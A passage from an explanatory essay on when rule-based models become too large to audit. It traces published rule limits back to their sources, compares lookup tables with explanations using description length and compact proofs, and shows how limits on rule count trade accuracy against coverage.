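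He recommends using several small firewalls instead of one large one. Splitting 1,000 rules into ten sets of 100 would reduce the number of rule pairs from 499,500 to 49,500. This works only if the sets are separate. If the same traffic passes through two firewalls, someone still has to check how their rules combine.

### When is a rule set unauditable?

A rule set is *unauditable* if it could contain a wrong rule that a competent reviewer would probably not find in the time allowed. The definition sets no maximum number of rules because auditability also depends on the reviewer, the time, the available software and the type of error. A team might audit in a month a set that one doctor could not audit in an afternoon. The same doctor might notice a rule about asthma in a set of 200 but miss a rule that is harmful only when combined with two others.

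As a rough example, suppose software has already dealt with the gaps and conflicts, and a doctor has four hours to check whether each rule is medically sound. At five minutes per rule, the doctor can check 48 rules. Suppose the doctor recognises a wrong rule 80% of the time and doesn't know which rules to check first. In the average pneumonia model, which has 204 rules, the chance of finding any given wrong rule is then 48/204 × 80%, or about 19%. With more than 76 rules, that chance falls below one half, so the set would be unauditable under these conditions. At thirty seconds per rule, the doctor could read all 204 within the four hours, but would probably recognise far fewer errors.

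Approval after such a review is weak evidence that every rule is correct. If one in five models of this kind contained a wrong rule, and the doctor checked 48 of the 204 rules and found no errors, the chance that this model contained one would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

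## Where do the published limits come from?

The doctor's limit of 48 rules in that example depends on how long we assume each rule takes to check. Researchers who build rule-learning programs often quote a fixed limit instead. Recent papers mention about ten rules, 15 to 20 rules, and a "complexity" of 50. A fourth number, in official US guidance, limits how many reasons a lender gives a refused applicant. Of the four, only the 50 is attributed to an experiment on readers, and that number doesn't appear in the experiment.

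### Ten rules

In their background section, Yuan and colleagues remark in brackets that lists of more than about ten rules become daunting, but they cite no source. The surrounding sentence is about finding rules that share a set of conditions, which they expect to be laborious and error-prone with more than a handful of rules. They add that nobody had yet completed a study of how the number and length of rules affect understanding. Their own study doesn't test this, because it keeps the content of the rules fixed and changes only the layout.

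The remark is plausible as the impression of people who design such displays, but it is about rules written out as text. If ten is about right for those, the limit should be higher for the quicker column layout they tested.

### Fifteen to twenty rules

Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, present a program that builds rule sets which stay similar when the data change slightly. They write that a person can audit a set of fewer than "20 or so" rules by hand for unfairness or bias. Later they give a manageable number as 15 to 20 at most, and elsewhere as 10 to 20. They cite their own earlier paper for the first figure, and that paper plus two others for the second.

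All three cited papers introduce algorithms. Liu and Mazumder's *FIRE* (2023) extracts a small set of rules from a large collection of decision trees. Its opening illustration has 16 rules, but users can choose the size by varying a penalty and comparing the resulting models. Its readability argument is more about conditions than rules, which is a reason to count something other than rules. In the illustration, choosing rules from the same few trees left 44% fewer branching questions than choosing each of the 16 from a different tree, because neighbouring rules share conditions.

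Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, require an interpretable model to be simple, stable and accurate. They relate simplicity to the size of the model and the number of operations behind a prediction, but give no number when they state the requirement. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a rigorous definition of interpretability. Their first example uses seven rules to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and they think a reader can grasp these rules "at a glance". They offer this as an illustration, and the claim is about seven rules rather than 20.

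The third citation, *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (Wei, Dash and colleagues, 2019), describes a way to search an enormous number of possible rules without listing them all. A paper like this can show that other researchers also build small models, but only observing people as they try to audit models of that size would show whether they can.

"Audited by hand" is also a much stronger claim than "manageable". In *MOSS*, every rule that matches a case contributes a number, and the prediction is the sum. A reviewer could read 15 rules and notice one that mentions an applicant's sex. But 15 rules can match or fail to match in up to 32,768 combinations, and each combination may give a different total. The reviewer also can't tell from the rules alone whether the totals favour one group, because that depends partly on how often members of each group match each rule.

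### A complexity of 50

The most specific limit comes from *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026), which presents a neural network that can be converted exactly into rules. The paper states that rule sets with a complexity above 50 become "functionally unintelligible", and its first chart shades the region below 50 green. The three researchers disclose that they are affiliated with a company that sells products based on the method.

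Complexity here means the total number of conditions in the model, counting a condition again each time it appears, plus one for a constant that the model adds to every score. One of their models estimates the probability of heart disease:

| Part of the model | Adds to the score | Counts towards complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain is of a type not caused by the heart | −0.83 | 1 |
| Exercise brings on chest pain | 0.97 | 1 |
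| A section of the heart trace is flat during exercise | 1.13 | 1 |
| A combination of cholesterol, chest pain type and heart trace | 1.40 | 7 |
| A combination of those three and maximum heart rate | −1.03 | 4 |
| Constant | −1.04 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

A patient who matches only the second and third rows scores 0.97 + 1.13 − 1.04 = 1.06, which a standard formula converts to a probability of 74%. The reader needs the weights to calculate this, but complexity does not include them. In another example, a model that sorts iris flowers into three species has a complexity of 7 but 13 weights, because one condition can have a different weight for each species.

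The number of rules in the heart model depends on how a rule is defined. Soegeng and colleagues allow "or" inside a rule, so they would count five. If a rule can join conditions only with "and", as in the loan model, the two combinations split into three rules and two rules, for a total of eight.

Soegeng and colleagues cite the 2019 paper by Lage and colleagues for the limit of 50, but that paper contains no such limit. Its longest rule sets had ten lines, and even those did not make readers significantly less accurate. Soegeng and colleagues also write that mental effort rises non-linearly with complexity. But Lage and colleagues fitted straight lines to their response times, which treats each extra line as adding the same number of seconds and can't show a point where readers suddenly stop coping.

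The longer technical report on the same experiment doesn't support the claim either, because it gives no size beyond which people failed to understand the rules. Its appendices describe pilot studies in which the team varied the number of lines and the use of "and" and "or", among other things. They found that joining conditions with "or" instead of "and" made no significant difference. The earlier experiment by Narayanan and colleagues also stopped at ten lines.

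The limit of 50 may have come from multiplying ten by five, because the largest rule sets in the 2019 experiment had ten lines with five terms in each recommendation. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the limit has two further problems. The five terms were part of the recommendation, such as "dairy or vegetables", while complexity is a count of conditions. And 50 would be the largest size that Lage and colleagues tested, not a size at which their participants failed.

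The count also depends on how the program shortens its rules. Before counting, it finds a shorter formula for each combination, much as Feldman did for his categories of amoeba. If a combination of features never occurred in the training data, the program may assign it whichever answer makes the formula shorter. For combinations of six features, this reduced the average count from 19.2 conditions to 7.1.

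Suppose the bank had never seen an applicant like E, who has no steady job and a missed payment but does have a guarantor. The program could approve or refuse E depending on which answer needs fewer conditions. The shorter rules would be easier to read, but a reviewer could not tell from them that the decision about E had no evidence behind it. A whole-set audit is meant to find such cases, so low complexity can make a model look easier to audit while hiding what the auditor needs to find.

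Soegeng and colleagues do not apply the limit of 50 strictly. In their main results, the average complexity of their models was above 50 on 20 of the 28 data sets, and reached 300 on one about crime. They chose these models to balance performance and size, and their program can produce smaller ones. Still, if 50 were a real boundary, most of the models they present as interpretable would be unintelligible.

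### Four reasons for one applicant

The remaining limit is in the official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. The regulation does not specify how many, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary cites no study for this number.

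Congress passed the act in 1974 and added the right to a statement of reasons in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulation, and its staff's commentary included the advice about four reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over the regulation in 2011 and kept the advice. Congress used the same number in a 2003 law on credit scores, this time as a maximum. Consumers who receive their score also get up to four key factors that lowered it, plus a fifth if recent credit enquiries were a factor and are not among the four.

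Neither text limits the size of the model. In the loan example, applicant F matches Rules 2 and 4, so the bank could give three reasons: no steady job, a missed payment and no guarantor. A bank with 5,000 rules could give F the same three reasons. The commentary describes ways to select reasons from a scoring system, such as finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below other applicants' average.

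Four reasons may be enough for a person who wants to know what went wrong or check the file for a mistake, but they are less useful to someone planning to apply again. An applicant who falls short in seven ways could fix all four the lender named and still be refused for the other three. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can satisfy the guidance without revealing any of the model's rules.

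### Conventions and findings

Side by side, the four limits have little in common:

| Limit | What it counts | Intended reader | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Rules in a text list | Anyone trying to understand a model | Interpreting the list | A remark by Yuan and colleagues, with no source |
| 15 to 20 | Rules whose contributions are added up | Practitioners in high-stakes fields | Checking by hand for unfairness or bias | Citations in *MOSS* to papers about algorithms |
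| 50 | Conditions, plus one for the constant | Experts in the subject | Understanding the whole model | A citation in *TT-SPARSE* to an experiment that does not contain the limit |
| 4 | Reasons for one decision | A refused applicant | Learning why the lender refused | Official judgment, with no study cited |

The first three limits can't be ranked by strictness without knowing how long the rules are. A set of 18 rules with four conditions each has 72 conditions, so it meets the limit of 20 rules but breaks the limit of 50 conditions. A set of 30 rules with one condition each meets the limit of 50 conditions but breaks the limit of 20 rules. Both sets break the limit of ten rules.

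Such numbers are reasonable as working conventions. Liu and Mazumder compared seven methods, three of them versions of their own, on 30 data sets, and set every method to produce 15 rules "for a fair comparison". They found that larger rule sets were more accurate and more stable, so a method allowed 60 rules would have had an advantage over one limited to 15.

Their measure of stability shows why the size has to be fixed. They train a method on two slightly different versions of the data and calculate

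stability = 2 × (rules in both sets) ÷ (rules in the first set + rules in the second set).

If both sets have 15 rules and share six, the stability is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. The stability is also 0.4 (30 ÷ 75) if the method produces 15 rules the first time and 60 the second, and all of the first 15 reappear. The same score can therefore mean that the method replaced most of its rules or that it kept them all and added more. When the size is fixed, the score measures only how many rules reappear.

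When the goal is to compare methods, 15 rules doesn't have to be the right number for human readers. A comparison at 12 or 18 rules would be just as fair, and a careful researcher would try several sizes to see whether the ranking of the methods changes. Liu and Mazumder repeated their experiment at other sizes, and they recommend 10, 15 or 20 rules as starting points. A small set also reduces the computation their method needs, which is another legitimate reason for a convention. Complexity is also useful for comparison, because it lets Soegeng and colleagues put decision trees, rule lists and weighted rules on one scale.

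The convention can mislead someone who uses it to decide whether a model is safe to approve. A hospital that reads that people can audit 20 rules by hand might give a reviewer an hour to check 19 rules and assume that the reviewer would find any serious mistake. Another hospital might delete a useful rule to get from 21 to 20, and lose accuracy for no demonstrated gain in understanding. Either hospital could instead have tested its own reviewers on its own rules.

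Citations can make this worse. A later paper could cite both *TT-SPARSE* and Lage and colleagues for the limit of 50, and readers would reasonably assume that two studies had found it. Researchers can avoid this by describing what they did, as in "we compared all methods at 15 rules", which is accurate and needs no citation. To claim that people cannot understand more than 50 conditions, they would need an experiment in which people failed to understand more than that.

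## When does a table of cases stop being an explanation?

The limits that researchers quote count rules or conditions, and both counts depend on what a rule may contain. Suppose the bank starts to record ten yes/no facts about each applicant, all of them good signs, such as savings or a steady job. That makes 1,024 possible applicants, and a lookup table needs a row for each. Four different policies could lie behind such a table:

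- *Any of three*: approve anyone who has savings, a steady job or a guarantor.
- *At least five*: approve anyone who has five or more of the ten good signs.
- *Odd number*: approve anyone who has an odd number of good signs.
- *Random*: toss a coin for each row and write down the result.

A clerk with the right table could apply any of these policies without a mistake. But they differ enormously when the bank writes them as rule sets that list the approvals and refuse everyone else by default:

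| Policy | Rules | Conditions per rule | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 3 | 1 | One sentence |
| At least five | 252 | 5 | One sentence |
| Odd number | 512 | 10 | One sentence |
| Random | Roughly 90 to 300 | Mostly 7 to 9 | Usually the table itself |

The at-least-five policy needs 252 rules because there are 252 ways to choose five signs out of ten, and each needs its own rule. An applicant with exactly five signs matches only the rule for those five. The bank could list the refusals instead and approve everyone else. That takes only 210 rules, but each has six conditions, so the total number of conditions stays at 1,260. The odd-number policy is worse because no two approved applicants can share a rule, as with the second species of amoeba in Feldman's experiment.

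The random policy needs fewer rules than the odd-number policy because some neighbouring rows have the same answer by luck and can be merged. The random policy is therefore simpler by rule count, even though anyone can apply the odd-number policy by counting.

If the bank allows points scores as well as rules, the at-least-five policy fits on one line, with one point for each good sign and approval at five points. The odd-number policy also gets shorter if rules may refer to intermediate concepts. *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* (2020) uses an odd-number policy with five features, which takes 16 ordinary rules. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (2021) computes the answer in steps. The first step works out whether the last two features contain an odd number of yeses, the next adds the feature before them, and so on. Each step takes two rules with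 two conditions each, so ten features need 18 rules and 36 conditions instead of 512 rules and 5,120 conditions.

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the stepwise version is much easier to understand, although an intermediate concept such as "an odd number of the last four good signs" would mean little to a loan officer. They also mention a study in which researchers encouraged people to give such concepts meaningful names but could not confirm that this helped.

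Whatever language the bank picks in advance, a random policy will almost certainly have no description much shorter than its table. There are 2^1,024 ways to fill in the table but fewer than 2^1,014 descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. A hospital's list of which patient is in which bed can't be replaced by a rule either, though nobody would call the list an explanation.

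### Description length

A fairer comparison than the number of rules is the cost of everything a reader needs to reconstruct the decisions. *Description length* measures this in bits:

L(H) + L(D given H).

D is the data, here the 1,024 decisions, and H is a hypothesis about them, such as a rule set. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the length of the extra information a reader needs to recover the data from it, such as a list of its errors.

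With the rows in a fixed order, the plain table takes 1,024 bits, one for each decision. A rule takes about 16 bits, because it can require each of the ten signs to be present, require it to be absent, or leave it out. A points score takes 14 bits, ten to record which signs earn a point and four to record the pass mark.

| Policy | As a table | As a rule set | In a better language |
|---|---|---|---|
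| Any of three | 1,024 | 48 | 14, as a points score |
| At least five | 1,024 | 4,032 | 14, as a points score |
| Odd number | 1,024 | 8,192 | 10, as a list of signs to count |
| Random | 1,024 | Over 1,400 | None |

The 252 rules for the at-least-five policy are nearly four times as long as the table they are supposed to summarise. An auditor would be better off with the table, and far better off with the points score.

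These figures assume that the reader already knows what a points score is. Explaining this in 200 characters, at eight bits each, would take 1,600 bits, which is more than the table takes. The bank can't avoid the problem by naming a random table "Policy Q", because the reader would then need a dictionary that contains the table. The choice of language matters a lot with only 1,024 decisions, although researchers who use description length often point out that it matters little when there are enough data.

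The second part of the sum allows for exceptions. Suppose the bank follows the at-least-five policy except for eight applicants. Identifying each exception takes ten bits, so the total is 14 + 80 = 94 bits, still less than a tenth of the table. With this simple way of listing them, the table is shorter only when there are more than 101 exceptions. The shorter version also gives an auditor a good place to start, since someone should be able to explain why those eight applicants are different.

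*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses the same sum to distinguish memorising from understanding. The description of a system that memorises grows with the amount of data, while the description of one that has found a regularity does not. An eleventh good sign would double the bank's table to 2,048 rows but add only one bit to the points score.

Freeborn adds that a short description is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a system can also compress its data by using a misleading shortcut. For example, an image classifier might recognise an animal by its usual background. The asthma rule also shortened the description of the hospital records, but it was dangerous. An auditor can use description length to distinguish a table from a generalisation, but not to judge whether the generalisation is safe to use.

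### Is understanding a kind of compression?

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) goes further and argues that understanding consists of compression. On this view, one person understands something better than another if they can produce more of the useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the general plan and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest. Similarly, a clerk who knew the at-least-five policy could rewrite a lost page of the bank's table, but a clerk who had only the table could not.

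Some explanations don't seem to compress anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he says a meeting ran long, although she can't derive anything else from it. He replies that understanding comes in degrees, and that his wife understands his lateness better because she knows what makes meetings run long. A refused applicant who hears "you missed a payment" is in the daughter's position. The reason may explain that one decision well, but an auditor needs to understand more than that.

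Zip files are a harder problem. A zip program can shrink the text of an astronomy book, but nobody would say that the program understands astronomy or that the zip file explains it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, answer that explanations are only those compressions that help someone understand. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain what makes a compression helpful, which is what an auditor wants to know. Wilkenfeld replies a little more specifically that he is interested in human understanding, and that a person could hardly store a proof as patterns in its strings of symbols, as a computer might.

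Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, offer a more useful test. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler later condensed the records into three laws. Suppose a stenographer had copied Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The copy would also be shorter than the original, because it would exploit patterns in the way Brahe wrote things down, but unlike Kepler's laws, it would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. The stenographer, like a zip program, would have found real patterns in the notation rather than in the planets' motions. Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the claim that understanding is the same thing as compression. On their account, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes compression possible because a person doesn't have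 to store what they can predict.

An auditor can test any shortened rule set by asking what it helps a reader predict. If the bank abbreviates "missed payment in the past year" to "MP", every rule gets shorter but nobody can predict anything new. Replacing 252 rules with a points score, however, lets a loan officer decide a case without looking anything up.

Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a case in which a smaller vocabulary makes statements longer. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives using only "not both". But "A or B" then becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and "A if and only if B" grows from two letters to 12. The reduction is a real discovery about logic, but it makes a poor language to think in. Rule sets also have a small vocabulary, only conditions joined by "and", so the at-least-five policy takes 1,260 conditions.

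People want models that are accurate and short enough to remember, demonstrate to others and teach. Queloz and Beckmann express this as the sum of future surprises and λ times the model's length. The λ term is much like the penalty on extra rules in an interpretability budget. When a builder cares only about accuracy, the result may be what they call opaque understanding, a model that predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to explain. A set of 5,000 accurate rules could fit that description even if each rule is in plain English.

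### A machine that answers from a table

Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* presents a classic thought experiment about a lookup table that is never wrong, as part of an argument about intelligence. The paper starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One weakness of the test is that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords in a fixed order of priority, with "father" above "everybody", and printed a stock reply to the first that matched. The program was in effect a rule list, and it was very good at fooling people in short conversations.

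Block therefore considered a stricter standard, that an intelligent system must be able to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then imagined a machine that meets this standard because its programmers have written out every possible sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that this machine would not be intelligent, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

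*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this, arguing that the machine's use of language disqualifies it, rather than its internal processes. That is plausible, since a table written last year can't answer sensibly about last week's news. The disagreement matters for audits because enough testing will expose a table if its answers always reveal what it is, but otherwise the auditor has to examine its internal processes.

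The machine is also impossible to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all 100-word conversations would need 10^400 entries. By comparison, physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The paper proposes a score that compares what a system can do with the storage it needs. A table with m entries of b bits each scores

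log₂ m ÷ (m × b).

Each entry in the bank's table needs ten bits for the applicant and one for the decision, so the score is 10 ÷ 11,264, or about 0.0009. An eleventh good sign would cut it by about half. The score correctly identifies a table, but a low score doesn't mean that a better description exists. The random policy and the at-least-five policy get the same score when written as tables, although only the second has a short alternative.

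Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its steps also match what happens inside the model. The two-out-of-three policy from the original loan model is behaviourally faithful, since it gives the right decision for all eight applicants. It is not explanatorily faithful, because the program uses four rules and a tie-break and never counts good signs. If the bank deleted Rule 4, the program would approve applicant E, who has only one good sign, and someone who knew only the policy would not have expected that.

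### Proofs that do not run every input

Researchers who study neural networks have found a way to measure the difference between a table and an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all of the almost 17 million possible inputs would prove how accurate it is, but this amounts to writing out its lookup table. If the researchers understand how the network works, they may be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less calculation.

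They found that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. Each step up, from 40 to 41 for example, attracts about 3.4 times as much attention. The researchers used different amounts of this knowledge in 102 kinds of proof, including these three:

| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
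| Split the network into its three main paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what each path does | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-step proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right about certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the more complicated inputs that combine them. The shortest of the three proofs groups many of the smaller numbers together and assumes the worst case for the group.

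The exhaustive proof gives the best guarantee but no insight into how the network works. The shortest proof requires the most insight, but guarantees only 70% accuracy for networks that are 99.9% accurate. Part of this gap is due to what the researchers don't understand. The network's parts contain small irregularities that look like noise, and unless someone can explain why these don't add up, a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

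Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length across different networks. Networks that matched their simplified account more closely tended to have better guarantees, but even in the clearest case, the closeness of the match explained only about 41% of the variation. This is reasonable evidence that the method measures how good an explanation is, at least for networks this small.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examines networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier studies had explained most of such a network but treated one layer as a black box, describing it by running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues call this a "null interpretation" that provides zero understanding of how the layer works. They found that the layer approximates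 the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each of its artificial neurons.

With that account, Yip and colleagues could put a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair. Their standard was lenient, because they counted any limit below 100% of the correct value as meaningful. A computer can also easily run all 3,481 pairs, so nobody needed the explanation to check this network. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the clock's size, and running every input is impractical for large networks.

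Description length can also show when an explanation has too many separate parts. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) studies sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. On images of handwritten digits, the autoencoder that used the fewest entries per image learned whole digits, much like examples from the data. The one with the shortest total description learned pen strokes that recur in many digits. The whole-digit dictionary is close to a lookup table, whereas the strokes can combine into digits the autoencoder has never seen.

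They make the same comparison for GPT-2, an early language model. A typical sparse dictionary of 25,000 entries describes the activity at each word or word fragment in 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the raw numbers. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text, but this comes from multiplying two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the sparse dictionary needs. Neither the 1,405 nor the 2,006 includes the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, and a dictionary with an entry for every possible text would need more than 10^600 entries.

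Later work has mostly tried to generalize such comparisons. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends short proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that guarantees some level of accuracy, then looks at how high the guarantee is and how much computation it takes. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) split description length into the complexity of an explanation and its faithfulness to the model. They set a minimum for faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it, rather than adding the two, so that an explanation can't make up for being wrong by being very short.

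Gauderis and colleagues also require that someone could reconstruct what each part of the model does from the explanation alone. Otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a valid description of any part of any network. They acknowledge that complexity depends on the reader, so they measure the model's structure instead. Experiments would have to test whether people find the resulting explanations simpler.

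### Consulting, predicting and explaining

Tables can still be easy to use. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people worked faster and more accurately with decision tables than with rules or trees. A clerk can also use a complete table to answer what-if questions, such as whether the decision would change if the same applicant had a guarantor. Freeborn agrees that lookup tables can be valuable when the range of cases is narrow.

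But those participants were *consulting* a table, which means finding the right entry and reading off the answer. *Predicting* means getting the answer right without the entry, and *explaining* means saying what the decision depends on. A person can consult the random table perfectly for years and still be unable to predict or explain its answers. With the eight-row loan table, the same person might soon notice the two-out-of-three policy and be able to do all three.

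How well people predict a system can also differ from how well they explain it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each in class A or B. There was no real AI. The researchers had added a peak to every line in class A and a dip to every line in class B, among random peaks and dips of similar size. Colours on the chart marked the part of the line that mattered, but did not indicate the class. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, predicted another 20 without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

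For 51 of the participants, the colours were always in the right place. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, which someone who guesses has only a 0.6% chance of doing. Their descriptions of the pattern were:

| Description | People |
|---|---|
| Correct (local peaks and dips) | 12 |
| Incorrect | 9 |
| No pattern | 2 |

So almost half of the accurate predictors could not state the rule. Of the 14 people who described it correctly, 12 also predicted well. Baer and colleagues caution that an abstract pattern is hard to put into words and that short written answers are hard to grade, so some of the 11 may have understood more than they wrote. Still, an auditor has to write a report, and one who predicts well but names the wrong pattern would give a misleading account of the model.

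People can be wrong about how well they understand, so it is safer to test them. In another group, the researchers shifted the colours so that they covered only 55% of the part that mattered. These participants got 52.5% of the lines right, hardly better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

The bank could test whether a table explains its policy by covering some rows at random and asking a reader to fill them in and give a reason. If the reader can only look up the remaining rows, the table has not helped to explain the policy, even if every entry is correct. The result depends on the reader and the layout as well as on the policy. A clerk might never notice the at-least-five policy in 1,024 rows sorted by applicant number, but would probably see it quickly if someone sorted them by the number of good signs.

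### Auditing a table

Even a table that explains nothing has advantages for an auditor. Each applicant matches exactly one row, so the auditor can judge each decision without thinking about the others. Correcting a row leaves the other 1,023 decisions unchanged, while editing a rule in a list can change others. At thirty seconds a row, checking the bank's whole table would take about eight and a half hours. But with 20 features instead of ten, the same check would take more than four working years.

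An auditor who can't check every row has little reason to trust any particular unchecked row. In the random table, an auditor can't use 1,000 correct entries to work out what the other 24 should be. A random sample provides some evidence about the total number of errors, but if 28 of the 1,024 entries were wrong, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20. An auditor who found no errors in the sample also wouldn't know where any remaining ones were or how much harm they could do.

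With the points score, the auditor can check all 1,024 decisions at once by reading which signs earn a point and what the pass mark is. If one of the ten signs should not have earned a point, the bank wrongly approves 126 types of applicant, compared with one type for a single wrong approval in a table. But the auditor can find that mistake by reading a single line, provided the bank's program uses the score and not a table that mostly agrees with it.

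## What does a limit on rules cost in accuracy and coverage?

Few real decisions follow a policy as tidy as "at least five good signs out of ten", so when a builder limits the size of a model, the learning program usually has to leave out something true. How the builder sets the limit determines what the program leaves out.

### Which rules a limit removes

With a hard cap, the program looks for the best model with at most k rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), for example, reduces large collections of decision trees to 10, 15, 20 or 25 rules. With a penalty, the program minimises the error rate plus λ for each rule, so at λ = 0.01 an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

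Imagine that a hospital trains such a program on 10,000 past patients. There are five candidate rules, and no two of them correct the same errors:

| Errors the rule corrects | Share of patients | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | Cap of three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8% | keep | keep | keep |
| 400 | 4% | keep | keep | keep |
| 150 | 1.5% | keep | keep | keep |
| 120 | 1.2% | keep | keep | drop |
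| 50 | 0.5% | drop | keep | drop |

The last rule might keep the hospital from sending home 50 patients with a rare lung disease. Even if it is right about all of them, it lowers the error rate by only 0.005 and adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the program drops it. With the cap, whether the program keeps a rule depends on how many errors the other rules correct. The fourth rule corrects 120 errors, but the program drops it because three other rules correct more.

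The hospital could prevent this by giving some errors more weight. If wrongly sending home one of these patients counts as ten errors, the last rule prevents the equivalent of 500 errors, which is easily enough to keep it. But somebody has to know in advance that these errors are more serious.

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use a cap and a penalty together. They fix the maximum number of rules, then minimise

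errors + α × √(n ÷ m) × (number of conditions),

where n is the number of past cases, m is the number of yes/no features, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 100 features and α = 1, each condition has to correct more than 10 errors in 10,000 cases, or more than 100 in a million. As a share of all cases, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. A group that makes up 0.05% of patients would lose its one-condition rule in the smaller data set and keep it in the larger one. With λ = 0.01, the hospital's threshold would stay at 1% however many records it collected.

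### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

The learning program of Lakkaraju and colleagues weighs more than errors and size. It gives each rule set a score made up of seven terms, each with its own weight, and looks for the set with the highest total. It rewards:

- few rules
- few conditions in total
- little overlap between rules with the same decision
- little overlap between rules with different decisions
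- at least one rule for each possible decision
- few cases that a rule matches but gets wrong
- many cases that at least one rule gets right

The program has no separate term for coverage. Covering a case raises the total only if some rule gets that case right, and lowers it if a rule gets the case wrong. A rule that covers many people but is only fairly accurate can therefore lower the total.

Take a bank that approves everyone by default and is considering three more rules, each with two conditions. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, none of whom matches more than one rule:

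| Rule | Applicants matched | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 100 | 95 |
| B: approve | 500 | 450 |
| C: approve | 300 | 240 |
| Default: approve | 100 | 70 |

Let the last of the seven terms have a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 1. Rule C gains 0.2 × 240 = 48 for its right decisions. It loses 60 for its wrong ones, 1 for being a rule and 2 for its conditions, so it lowers the total by 15 and the program drops it. Rule B raises the total by 37 and stays. A program that counts only errors and rules would drop both, because each approves people whom the default would approve anyway:

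| Rules kept | Coverage | Accuracy on covered cases | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| A and B | 60% | 90.8% | 85.5% |
| A | 10% | 95.0% | 85.5% |

Every version of the model makes exactly the same decisions, but someone who sees only the third column might think that the model improves as it shrinks. The one-rule version is also the easiest to simulate. But it puts 900 applicants into a single default group, which hides that the bank is right about 90% of some of them and 70% of others. An auditor might want to send the less certain ones to a loan officer. If the default were to refuse, most refused applicants would learn only that no rule had matched them.

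Lakkaraju and colleagues accepted only weights that left at most 15% of cases uncovered and produced at most 15 rules, among other limits. On their medical records, they got 12 rules with about 38 conditions in total, which left 13% of patients uncovered. An older program called CN2 needed 38 rules and about 370 conditions, and left 14% uncovered. CN2 was somewhat more accurate, scoring 0.648 against 0.612 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shorter set gives the reader about a tenth as many conditions to check, but scores 0.036 lower. The difference was only about 0.012 on the bail and school records.

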